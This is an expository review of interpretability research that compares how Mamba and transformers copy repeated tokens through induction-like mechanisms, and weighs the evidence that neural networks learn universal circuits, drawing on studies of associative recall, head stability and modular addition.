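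Even though the layer writes the pair one position after B, the pair is available in time. The second A can appear right after B at the earliest, and the layer updates its state before reading from it, so copying works even in A B A. The delay slightly shortens the prefix the layer can match. At the position after B, the four-token window covers the current token, B, A and one token before A. A layer that writes there can match a prefix of at most two tokens unless earlier layers help, while a layer that wrote at B could match three.

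The delay would also distort the results of the standard test for induction heads. Researchers can use the formula above to compute attention-like weights for Mamba and score them as they would a head's attention weights. But layer 17's weight should fall one position after the position that the prefix-matching score counts, so a layer that copies reliably could score close to zero.

### Why Mamba first looked like direct retrieval

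Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, trained small models from scratch on associative recall, a task that consists almost entirely of copying. Each text lists key-value pairs and ends with one of the keys, and the model has to give that key's value. After "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1" and the query "C", the answer is 3. Each text had 32 pairs from a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, and only the answer counted towards the loss.

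The comparison covered seven architectures, each with two layers and tested at five widths from 16 to 256. One was an ordinary attention model, and another, Based, was a hybrid that alternates short convolutions with linear attention, a form of attention that needs less computation. The others were Mamba, DeltaNet, Hyena, H3 and BaseConv, which use recurrence or convolutions in place of standard attention.

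To find the mechanism, the researchers replaced the relevant key in the list, which removed the information the model needed to answer. They then put back the vector from the original text at a single position between the two layers. If putting it back at the value's position restores the answer, the first layer has already joined the key to the value there, as a previous-token head would. If putting it back at the query's position restores the answer, the first layer has already done the retrieval. If putting it back at the key's position restores the answer, the second layer does both the joining and the retrieval. The table gives the probability of the right answer at width 256.

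| Model | Original text | Key replaced | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0% | 4.8% | 5.3% | 100.0% | 4.3% |
| Based | 98.5% | 7.4% | 8.3% | 98.5% | 7.1% |
| Mamba | 90.3% | 4.9% | 5.3% | 5.4% | 90.3% |
| DeltaNet | 84.8% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 0.5% | 84.7% |
| Hyena | 29.9% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 1.6% | 29.9% |

H3 and BaseConv never exceeded 9% accuracy. Attention and Based store the key at the value's position, while Mamba, DeltaNet and Hyena have the answer at the query's position after one layer, a pattern Arora and colleagues called direct retrieval. Only one Mamba checkpoint, at width 32, retrieved the answer in its second layer. Mamba did not need a second layer. At width 256, it reached 96.25% accuracy with one layer and 91.25% with two, while the attention model and Based failed with one layer.

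This test checks only between layers, so it finds nothing at the value's position if a model joins the pair and retrieves it inside its first layer. The circuit that Wang and colleagues traced would produce this result.

GPT-2's pointer arithmetic would also look the same, even though it takes two layers, because its first step changes only the query. The attention models here had absolute position embeddings, as GPT-2 does, but still stored the key at the value. On this task, at least, training led to the previous-token route, although both routes were probably available.

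The first clue to what happens inside the layer came from its convolution, which normally spans four tokens in Mamba. When Arora and colleagues shortened it, the model still learned the task with a span of two, but failed with a span of one or with no convolution. A span of one doesn't mix neighboring tokens, so the key can't be combined with its value. The mixing resembles the smeared keys that Olsson and colleagues gave some of their transformers, but it is part of Mamba's standard design and affects what the layer stores as well as which tokens it draws on.

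The convolution is probably not enough by itself, since Hyena has one too and did badly.

Arora and colleagues then repeated the restoration inside each layer, at the output of the convolution. Ten Mamba checkpoints had learned the task to a meaningful degree. In nine of them, the first layer's convolution moved the key to the position of the next key, so in "A 2 C 3" the model links A with 2 at C. In the tenth, which had width 32, the key moved to the value's position in the second layer.

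That is the position after B, where Wang and colleagues found the pair entering the state. Between them, the two studies found the delay in a language model trained on ordinary text and in toy models trained on lists, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one training run or to come from the structure of English, which the lists don't have.

### Whether to call it induction

Arora and colleagues conclude that Mamba performs induction. They admit that Mamba is unusual in gathering the key and the value at the next key, but argue that this still meets their two-stage definition, in which a model first associates a key with its value and then retrieves the value when the key reappears.

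The conclusion depends on that definition. Only one of the ten checkpoints does induction by their earlier criterion, which tests for the key at the value's position, but all ten do by the two-stage criterion. The new measurements showed how the other nine work, but those nine count as doing induction because the wider definition includes direct retrieval.

Arora and colleagues' wider, two-stage definition would still exclude pointer arithmetic, which never associates A with B in advance, although Olsson and colleagues count heads that work this way as induction heads. A strict reading would therefore admit Mamba and exclude some of GPT-2's heads. The older definition excludes Mamba and admits those heads, because it depends on where an attention head attends and not on whether the model associated A with B beforehand.

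Under any definition, the architectures still differ in where they store information about earlier tokens. A previous-token head in a transformer writes to the residual stream, where every later head can use its output, including heads that have nothing to do with induction. Mamba stores the pair in the state of a single layer, and other layers receive only what that layer reads out. Ablating that layer would remove both stages at once, so ablation cannot separate them as it can in a transformer.

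Mamba can also learn the two-layer arrangement. Arora and colleagues built a second task, Associative Treecall, in which a key and its value need not be next to each other. It imitates sentences such as "John had chicken and Mary had pork", where working out who ate the chicken depends on sentence structure, because the number of words between "John" and "chicken" can vary. A random grammar generates strings with a hidden tree structure, and the model has to name a symbol's parent.

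Mamba matched or beat every other architecture on this task. Without its convolution, it still reached 93.4% at width 256, ahead of Based at 92.2%. In this version, restoring the vector at the value's position recovered the answer, so the model had learned to store the association in one layer and retrieve it in the next, much as the attention model does.

It is less clear why Mamba needed the convolution for associative recall but not here. Arora and colleagues point to the varying distance between key and value, which a short convolution with fixed weights handles badly. The vocabulary also differed, at 20 symbols against 8,192, and the grammar makes some pairings more likely than others. Models still did far better than chance after the researchers replaced the key, so some of their success came from memorising likely pairs. In a separate experiment, every architecture did much worse on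 the fifth of possible question-and-answer pairs that were held back from training.

Arora and colleagues acknowledge that all these models are small and trained on artificial tasks. They think the two-layer result may help to explain the induction-like mechanisms that Bick and others studied in Mamba models trained on natural language.

### Copying over long distances

In the literature on state-space models, "induction heads" often refers to a test. *Context-Selective State Space Models* (2025), for example, builds sequences from random symbols in which a "trigger" of one or more symbols appears exactly twice. A "target" follows the first trigger, and the model has to produce the target after the second. If the target has three symbols, the sequence ends with two zeros, which give the model positions for the last two symbols. A model that passes shows the behaviour, whatever mechanism it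 uses.

Gu and Dao (2023) used a copying test when they introduced Mamba. They trained two-layer models on sequences of 256 tokens with a vocabulary of 16, then tested them on lengths from 64 to 1,048,576, which is 4,096 times the training length. Mamba had a width of 64, and the other models had a width of 128. Wang and colleagues cite the work as evidence that Mamba can learn in context.

Suppose again that a is −1. For half the stored signal to survive a million tokens, Δ has to average less than 0.0000007 per token. Mohan and colleagues found values between roughly 0.01 and 0.1 in a language model. A model can therefore pass the million-token test only if it has learned to leave the state almost unchanged when it reads filler. That is feasible when filler is easy to recognise, but in ordinary text almost any pair of words might come up again.

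The test requires much less state capacity. With 16 possible tokens, the state has to track at most 16 different keys, half as many as in each of Arora and colleagues' lists.

Gu and Dao also compared different layers within the Mamba architecture on a related task, copying selected tokens. With Mamba's selective state, the model reached 99.8% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 56.4% when they replaced it with S4, an older state-space layer whose updates don't depend on the token, and to 28.4% with a Hyena layer. A long memory is therefore not enough for this kind of copying, because the model must also select what to store.

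Mohan and colleagues looked for induction in Mamba by giving the model repeated sequences and comparing its recurrent states at matching positions. The states were very similar, as measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. They also report that induction needs longer contexts in Mamba than in transformers and grows stronger as the repetition continues, which they illustrate with the growing size of the hidden state.

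This is weak evidence of copying. Older tokens fade from the state, so it depends mostly on recent ones, and two positions with the same recent tokens should have similar states whether or not the model uses that similarity to predict the next token. A growing state shows that the layer is accumulating something, but not what it is accumulating. The induction analysis includes no intervention connecting either measurement to the model's predictions. The claim about longer contexts is also hard to reconcile with the results of Wang and colleagues. They found that one earlier occurrence of a pair, 8 tokens back, added more than 9 logits in Mamba-130M, the size that Mohan and colleagues used for their main analyses.

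The fixed size of the state limits how much text Mamba can copy word for word. A random token from a vocabulary of 65,536 carries 16 bits of information, so 10,000 such tokens carry 160,000 bits. A transformer's store of keys and values grows with the text, but a state of 5,000 numbers with 32 bits each can hold at most 160,000 bits, however long the text is. Perfect copying is impossible beyond that limit, and a trained model will probably start making mistakes much earlier. Arora and colleagues cite a result by Jelassi and others that direct retrieval has asymptotically worse capacity than induction. Capacity does not explain every failure, though. The 32 pairs in Arora and colleagues' lists carry at most 832 bits, which would fit into 26 numbers, but Mamba still gave the right answer a probability of only 90%. It more likely has difficulty keeping the pairs apart when writing and reading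 them.

### Training phases in other architectures

These results describe finished models, so they don't show whether copying appears as suddenly during training in Mamba as it does in transformers. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) made the closest comparison in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*. They trained a Pythia-style transformer, a Mamba model and an RWKV model, all with 130 to 169 million parameters. RWKV is a recurrent network that can process a whole text in parallel during training. For each of six random seeds, the three architectures received the same web text in the same order, about 2 billion tokens in total. They saved 73 checkpoints of each run.

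At every checkpoint, Michaelov and colleagues compared the model's probabilities for tens of thousands of words with simple statistics of the training text, such as how common each word is and how often it follows the previous one to four words. In all three architectures, the predictions first came to resemble word frequencies, then moved away from these towards the statistics of longer word sequences, and finally changed more slowly. From update 80 onwards, the predictions of any two runs had a correlation of at least 0.93, even across architectures. Michaelov and colleagues point out that in 2016 Karpathy and others found a similar progression in older recurrent networks.

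This is strong evidence that architecture makes little difference to how a small model learns the common patterns of its training text. It is much weaker evidence about copying, which Michaelov and colleagues did not measure. The statistics come from the whole training text, whereas an induction head uses pairs from the current text. Each test word also had only a single sentence as context, and a single sentence rarely contains a repeated pair. If a model learned to copy at some point between two checkpoints, these curves might barely change.

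The evidence on RWKV's internals is also indirect. Wang and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to split the activations of RWKV, Mamba and Pythia models into features, then looked for features that respond to the same text. RWKV's features matched Pythia's almost as well as Mamba's features did. Wang and colleagues did not trace RWKV's copying circuit, so this comparison doesn't show whether RWKV also joins a pair one position late.

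The phase change in copying might come earlier in Mamba than in a transformer, or be less abrupt. In transformers, it was shorter when Singh and colleagues supplied the previous-token head's output, and it came earlier with smeared keys. Mamba's convolution provides much the same help, although the model still has to learn the convolution's weights.

Michaelov and colleagues' checkpoints would be suitable for testing this. Their models were trained on 512 texts of 1,024 tokens per update. Aoyama and colleagues included the same setting in their timing experiments, and induction heads began to form after about 810 updates. Michaelov and colleagues' runs lasted 4,000 updates, so the transformer should have formed its induction heads well before the end. Giving every checkpoint random sequences that are each repeated once, and measuring the loss on the repeat, would show when each architecture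 learned to copy. This test would work equally well for all three architectures because it needs only the models' outputs.

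## What recurrence shows about universality

Transformers from many developers contain induction heads, and Mamba, which has no attention heads, copies repeated pairs by similar steps. This looks like good evidence for universality, but its strength depends on exactly what recurs and how much of the agreement comes from what the models have in common.

### From vision networks to attention heads

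Olsson and colleagues trace research on universality back to Li and others, who found that many neurons in a network respond much like neurons in a retrained version of the same network. In 2020, Olah and colleagues claimed more generally that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. They did not think correlated neurons were enough to prove this, because a neuron that detects fur and one that detects dogs' bodies would respond to many of the same pictures.

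One proposed stricter standard would require researchers to characterise several features and show that those features, and not just correlated ones, form in many models. They would then have to show that the same weight structure connects the features in each model.

Their own evidence fell short of this, and they called it anecdotal. They had seen two kinds of neuron in the vision models AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network. One kind detects curves, and the other detects boundaries between finely detailed and smooth areas. They had also seen such neurons in models trained on photographs of places instead of the usual ImageNet collection.

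Olah and colleagues cared whether universality holds because it affects what research is worth doing. If it holds in its strongest sense, researchers could draw up a "periodic table" of features that applies to every model. If it is mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a few important models and hope that these stop changing every year. If it is partly true, only some lessons would carry over between models.

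Olsson and colleagues applied the universality hypothesis to attention heads. They noted that other researchers already assumed that previous-token heads form in many transformers. They also called induction a universal attention pattern, and wrote that their analysis of how the heads match and copy "extends this claim of universality to the circuit level".

The evidence for that extension is much narrower than the evidence for the attention pattern, which recurs in models with up to 13 billion parameters. In earlier work, the researchers fully reverse-engineered one induction head in a small attention-only model. They say they have since done the same for others, but only in models with a few layers, and they could not do it for any model with MLP layers.

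### The argument in steps

The inference from induction heads to universality goes roughly like this:

1. The same test finds induction heads in nearly every transformer with more than one layer that anyone has examined.
2. Developers trained those models separately.
3. When separately trained models pass the same test, the likeliest explanation is that they learned the same circuit.
4. So networks trained on similar tasks tend to learn the same circuits.

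Even if the models do share the induction circuit, a conclusion about circuits in general rests on a single example.

### What passes the test

The published surveys support the first premise well. They use different scores and cut-offs, but every multi-layer model they cover has at least one head that passes.

A head can pass a behavioural test for induction with any mechanism that produces the right attention pattern, so passing doesn't show which mechanism it uses. GPT-2's pointer arithmetic and the standard two-head circuit both pass. A head that copies only after two matching tokens also passes, although its keys and queries must contain more information than those of a head that needs only one match.

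There is a reasonable case that most current models use some version of K-composition. Rotary models cannot easily use pointer arithmetic, an alternative mechanism, and removing previous-token heads from Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B destroyed their accuracy on Xu's induction test, as expected if they use the standard circuit. The case that most models share the same circuit is weaker, because Redwood's causal scrubbing showed that the textbook account leaves out much of what even a two-layer model does.

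The test also misses some copying, since some of Aoyama and colleagues' models learned to copy without any head that scored high on prefix matching. Models that copy therefore don't always share the attention pattern, and those that do may not share the wiring.

### How independent the models are

Forty models with similar architectures and training data provide much less evidence of universality than forty independent observations would. Nearly all of these language models are transformers, and nearly all were trained on web text split into subword tokens. Anthropic's models were even trained on the same text in the same order.

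Researchers have varied most of these ingredients, usually one or two at a time:

- Lee and colleagues retrained a small Pythia model on the same text in a different order, and induction still appeared suddenly.
- Anthropic's small models went through the same phase change when they trained only on books.
- Redwood trained its own two-layer models and reliably found induction heads, often with just one previous-token head in the first layer and one induction head in the second.
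- Aoyama and colleagues repeated some of their runs from other random starting points, and induction heads began to form at nearly the same moment.
- Singh and colleagues' transformers formed induction heads while learning to label images of characters, with no natural language or subword tokeniser involved.

Together, these results make it very unlikely that induction heads are an accident of one dataset, one team's code or one lucky initialisation. The main factor the models still share is the transformer architecture. The Mamba studies only partly address this, because they support the claim that models with different architectures learn similar steps, but not that they learn the same circuit.

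Shared training text is also a weak objection to universality in its usual form, which applies only to networks trained on similar tasks. It is a stronger objection to the wider claim by Olah and colleagues, which also covers networks trained on different tasks. Singh and colleagues' work on an image task is some evidence for that wider claim, though they designed the task so that a model could solve it only by using earlier examples.

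### When the text rewards copying

Lieberum reported that a model easily learned induction on artificial data with contexts of only four tokens, but Aoyama and colleagues found no induction heads on web text even with contexts of 16. Lieberum's explanation was that the minimum context length is generally a property of the data, not the model, because it depends on how useful induction is for the task.

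Repeated pairs of tokens are so common that a model that ignored them would predict ordinary text noticeably worse. Any capable language model would therefore learn to copy, whether or not networks tend to learn the same circuits, so the copying behaviour alone is almost no evidence for universality.

The attention pattern is better evidence of universality because the data do not dictate it. A transformer could copy the way Mamba does, with two earlier heads writing A and B into the position after B and a later head finding A there and copying B from the same place. Such a model would predict repeated text well but score close to zero on prefix matching. In the models researchers have surveyed, some head attends to B itself, probably because this takes one earlier head instead of two. Training therefore seems to consistently produce the arrangement that needs fewer earlier heads.

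The best evidence on whether induction heads share the same wiring comes from models that could have used either the previous-token route or pointer arithmetic. There are only two such cases. Arora and colleagues' small attention models learned the previous-token route, while some of GPT-2's heads seem to use pointer arithmetic. Two cases are very few, but they are a reason not to assume that models converge on one wiring when they have a choice.

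A defender of universality could argue that convergence still counts when the data and the architecture force it. That is a good answer for anyone who only wants to know whether findings about induction will carry over to the next transformer. But it gives little reason to expect convergence on other circuits, which may be less useful or have several equally simple solutions.

### Whether induction is typical

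Induction may also be unrepresentative, because it is one of the simplest things two attention heads can do together and is useful on so much text. Olah and colleagues had the same doubt about their curve detectors and said more work was needed to find out whether these were "the exception or the rule".

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, compared all the attention heads of GPT-style models across training runs. They trained 26 configurations with 2 to 12 layers, starting each run from different random weights. The 12-layer configurations had 5 runs each and the others had 50. For each head in one run, they found the head in the same layer of another run whose attention on a set of prompts was most similar. They did this for every other run and averaged the similarities.

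In a model with eight layers of eight heads, average head stability was about 1.0 in the first layer and 0.70 in the fifth. In the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was usually between 40% and 80% of the way through. AdamW, a training algorithm that shrinks the weights slightly at every update, made the heads of the deeper models more alike and hardly changed how well the models predicted text. The residual stream was more stable than the heads, which suggests that different sets of heads can add up to similar results.

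Bali and colleagues conclude that circuits are less universal than the models' performance suggests. They did not analyze induction heads separately, but the induction heads that Xu found in a retrained 12-layer GPT-2 are about two thirds to three quarters of the way through the model, within the unstable range. Their method would also not suit induction heads very well, because they tested prompts of 5 to 50 tokens, which contain few repeated pairs. An induction head with nothing to copy mostly attends to the start of the text, as many other heads do, so it could closely match a head that does no induction.

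The similarity measure also depends on prompt length. Bali and colleagues treat each head's attention on a prompt as one long vector and take the cosine similarity. A head that spreads its attention evenly over the current and earlier tokens and a head that attends only to the first token have a similarity of 0.54 on a prompt of 10 tokens and 0.30 on one of 50. The shorter prompt gives a higher value because the first token can attend only to itself and the next few to only a few tokens, and these early tokens make up more of a short prompt. Bali and colleagues found that stability fell as prompts got longer and attributed this to more varied interactions between tokens, but some of the fall must come from the measure. A similarity of 0.70 also does not mean that 70% of a head's behaviour recurs.

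*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) describes a comparison of previous-token heads, which standard induction heads rely on, across Pythia models with different random seeds. Within each model size, the heads developed on a very regular schedule, but their positions varied much more. In the 14-million-parameter model, they tended to form in either layer 3 or layer 4. An induction head has to be in a later layer than the previous-token head it relies on, so a run can have a standard induction head in layer 4 if it has a previous-token head in layer 3, but not if its only one is in layer 4. Researchers who found the circuit in one run would therefore know roughly when to expect it in another, but not exactly where.

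### Networks that solve one task in different ways

The best-known counterexamples to universality come from small networks that do exact arithmetic. In modular addition, a network receives two numbers and must output the remainder when their sum is divided by a fixed number p. With p = 12, 8 + 6 is 2, as on a clock.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained one-layer transformers on this task with p = 59. Some of the networks represented the numbers as points on a circle, but they used the circle in two different ways. In the Clock algorithm, which Nanda and others had described earlier, the network adds the two angles. In the Pizza algorithm, it averages the two points and works out the answer from the direction of the midpoint. The two algorithms give a candidate answer c these scores:

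```
Clock:   cos( w(a + b − c) )
Pizza:   |cos( w(a − b)/2 )| · cos( w(a + b − c) )
```

Here w is the angle between neighbouring numbers. With p = 12 and w = 30°, three sums whose answer is 2 come out as follows:

| Sum | Angles | Clock score for 2 | Pizza score for 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 30° and 30° | 1 | 1 |
| 8 + 6 | 240° and 180° | 1 | 0.87 |
| 10 + 4 | 300° and 120° | 1 | 0 |

The points for 10 and 4 are on opposite sides of the circle, so their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. A Pizza network has to make up for this with other circles on which the numbers are in a different order. Zhong and colleagues found that one such network was 32.8% accurate when reduced to a single circle and 91.4% accurate with three.

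The algorithm a network learned depended on a small design choice, the proportion of ordinary attention to uniform attention, which treats all tokens alike. Networks with mostly uniform attention learned Pizza and those with mostly ordinary attention learned Clock, with a sharp boundary that moved as the networks got wider. Some networks combined the two, and only about a third of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in a circle at all. Clock and Pizza networks both reached perfect accuracy, so a behavioural test would not have distinguished them. GPT-2's treatment of position may be a similar case, in which a modest design difference allows another way to produce the same behaviour.

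Chance can also change the solution a network learns. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks to combine the elements of mathematical groups. In one task, the network is given two rearrangements of five objects and must output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing both. The networks represented each rearrangement as a matrix and multiplied the two matrices. They then scored each candidate answer by how close the product came to the identity matrix when multiplied by the candidate's inverse.

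Chughtai and colleagues trained small networks to combine rearrangements of a set of items. Several basic sets of matrices can represent these rearrangements, and the networks did not all learn the same ones. In 50 runs with the same architecture and task, most networks learned two sets, usually the same two, but some learned others or more than two. The order in which they learned them also varied. Chughtai and colleagues distinguish strong universality, in which similarly trained models learn the same features and circuits, from weak universality, in which models share underlying principles but implement them somewhat arbitrarily. They found evidence for the weak form and against the strong one, and suggested studying language models next, giving induction heads as an example.

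Stander and others then disputed even the shared algorithm. They reverse-engineered networks trained on the same kind of task under identical conditions and found a different method. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) describe that finding as a refutation of the earlier claim, but argue that the published solutions to modular addition are all versions of one abstract algorithm.

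They model the computation on the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number by combining several remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and of 10 when divided by 13. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 meets both. They propose that each group of neurons narrows down the answer in a similar but looser way, and that the network picks the answer on which the groups agree. They report that this describes networks with one to four layers, with or without trainable attention.

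Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and deny that Clock and Pizza are different circuits. They compared hundreds of circuits, treating all the neurons that belong to one learned representation as a single geometric object, and concluded that both kinds of network use equivalent representations. The two studies share several researchers, so they do not independently confirm the result.

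If McCracken and colleagues are right, modular addition is a poor counterexample to universality. But they present their algorithm as a template and accept that very different Clock and Pizza circuits can compute its features. So part of the dispute is about how abstractly to describe a network. The same question arose with induction when Arora and colleagues widened their definition and Mamba then met it. The description "find the earlier match and read off what followed" fits standard transformers, GPT-2 and Mamba. But a researcher can't tell from it which component to remove to stop a model from copying, or where the model stores the pair.

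The group networks also suggest which parts of a circuit should recur. In Chughtai and colleagues' own experiments, the matrix method recurred, but networks varied in which of the workable sets of matrices they used. Induction looks similar. Transformers share the step of attending to the token after the earlier match, which has no equally efficient substitute. They differ in which heads do this, which layers those heads are in, how many matching tokens they need and which earlier copy they favor, and several of these options probably work about equally well.

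### Four kinds of sameness

So far, different bodies of evidence support different combinations of the behaviour, the attention pattern, the wiring and the role, as the table shows.

| Evidence | Behaviour | Attention pattern | Wiring | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys of multi-layer transformers | Only where researchers also tested copying | Yes | Not tested | Not tested |
| Small attention-only models (Elhage and colleagues, Olsson and colleagues, Redwood) | Yes | Yes | Yes, in outline | Yes, for the fall in loss |
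| Retraining with other seeds, text or text order | Yes | Yes | Not tested | Not tested |
| Removing previous-token heads from three models (Xu) | Yes, at low accuracy | Yes | Partly, with weak controls | One synthetic test |
| Removing induction heads from larger models (Crosbie and Shutova, Yin and Steinhardt) | Not the focus | Yes | Not tested | Varies with model, task and method |
| Pythia models on the John and Mary sentences (Tigges and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Same steps, except in the smallest model | Stable, on one task |
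| Mamba (Wang and colleagues, Arora and colleagues) | Yes | Does not apply | Similar steps, different parts | Not compared |
| All heads across seeds (Bali and colleagues) | Similar performance | Weakest in the middle layers | Not tested | Not tested for induction |
| Modular addition and groups (Zhong and colleagues, Chughtai and colleagues, McCracken and colleagues) | Yes | Not compared | Differs in detail; disputed in the abstract | Does not apply |

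The wiring column matters most for the claim that networks learn the same circuits, but it has the least evidence. Only the small attention-only models come close to the standard that Olah and colleagues set, because models from two separate teams have the same weight structure. In models with MLPs, ablations show that induction heads depend on earlier heads, but they don't show that the connections match.

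Researchers could test this further without training new models, since Pythia models with several random seeds already exist. They could remove the previous-token heads from each model and measure how much copying survives. They could also match induction heads across seeds by applying Bali and colleagues' method to repeated random sequences, where induction heads have something to copy. If the induction heads matched closely but removing the previous-token heads had very different effects from seed to seed, the attention pattern would be universal even though the wiring differed.
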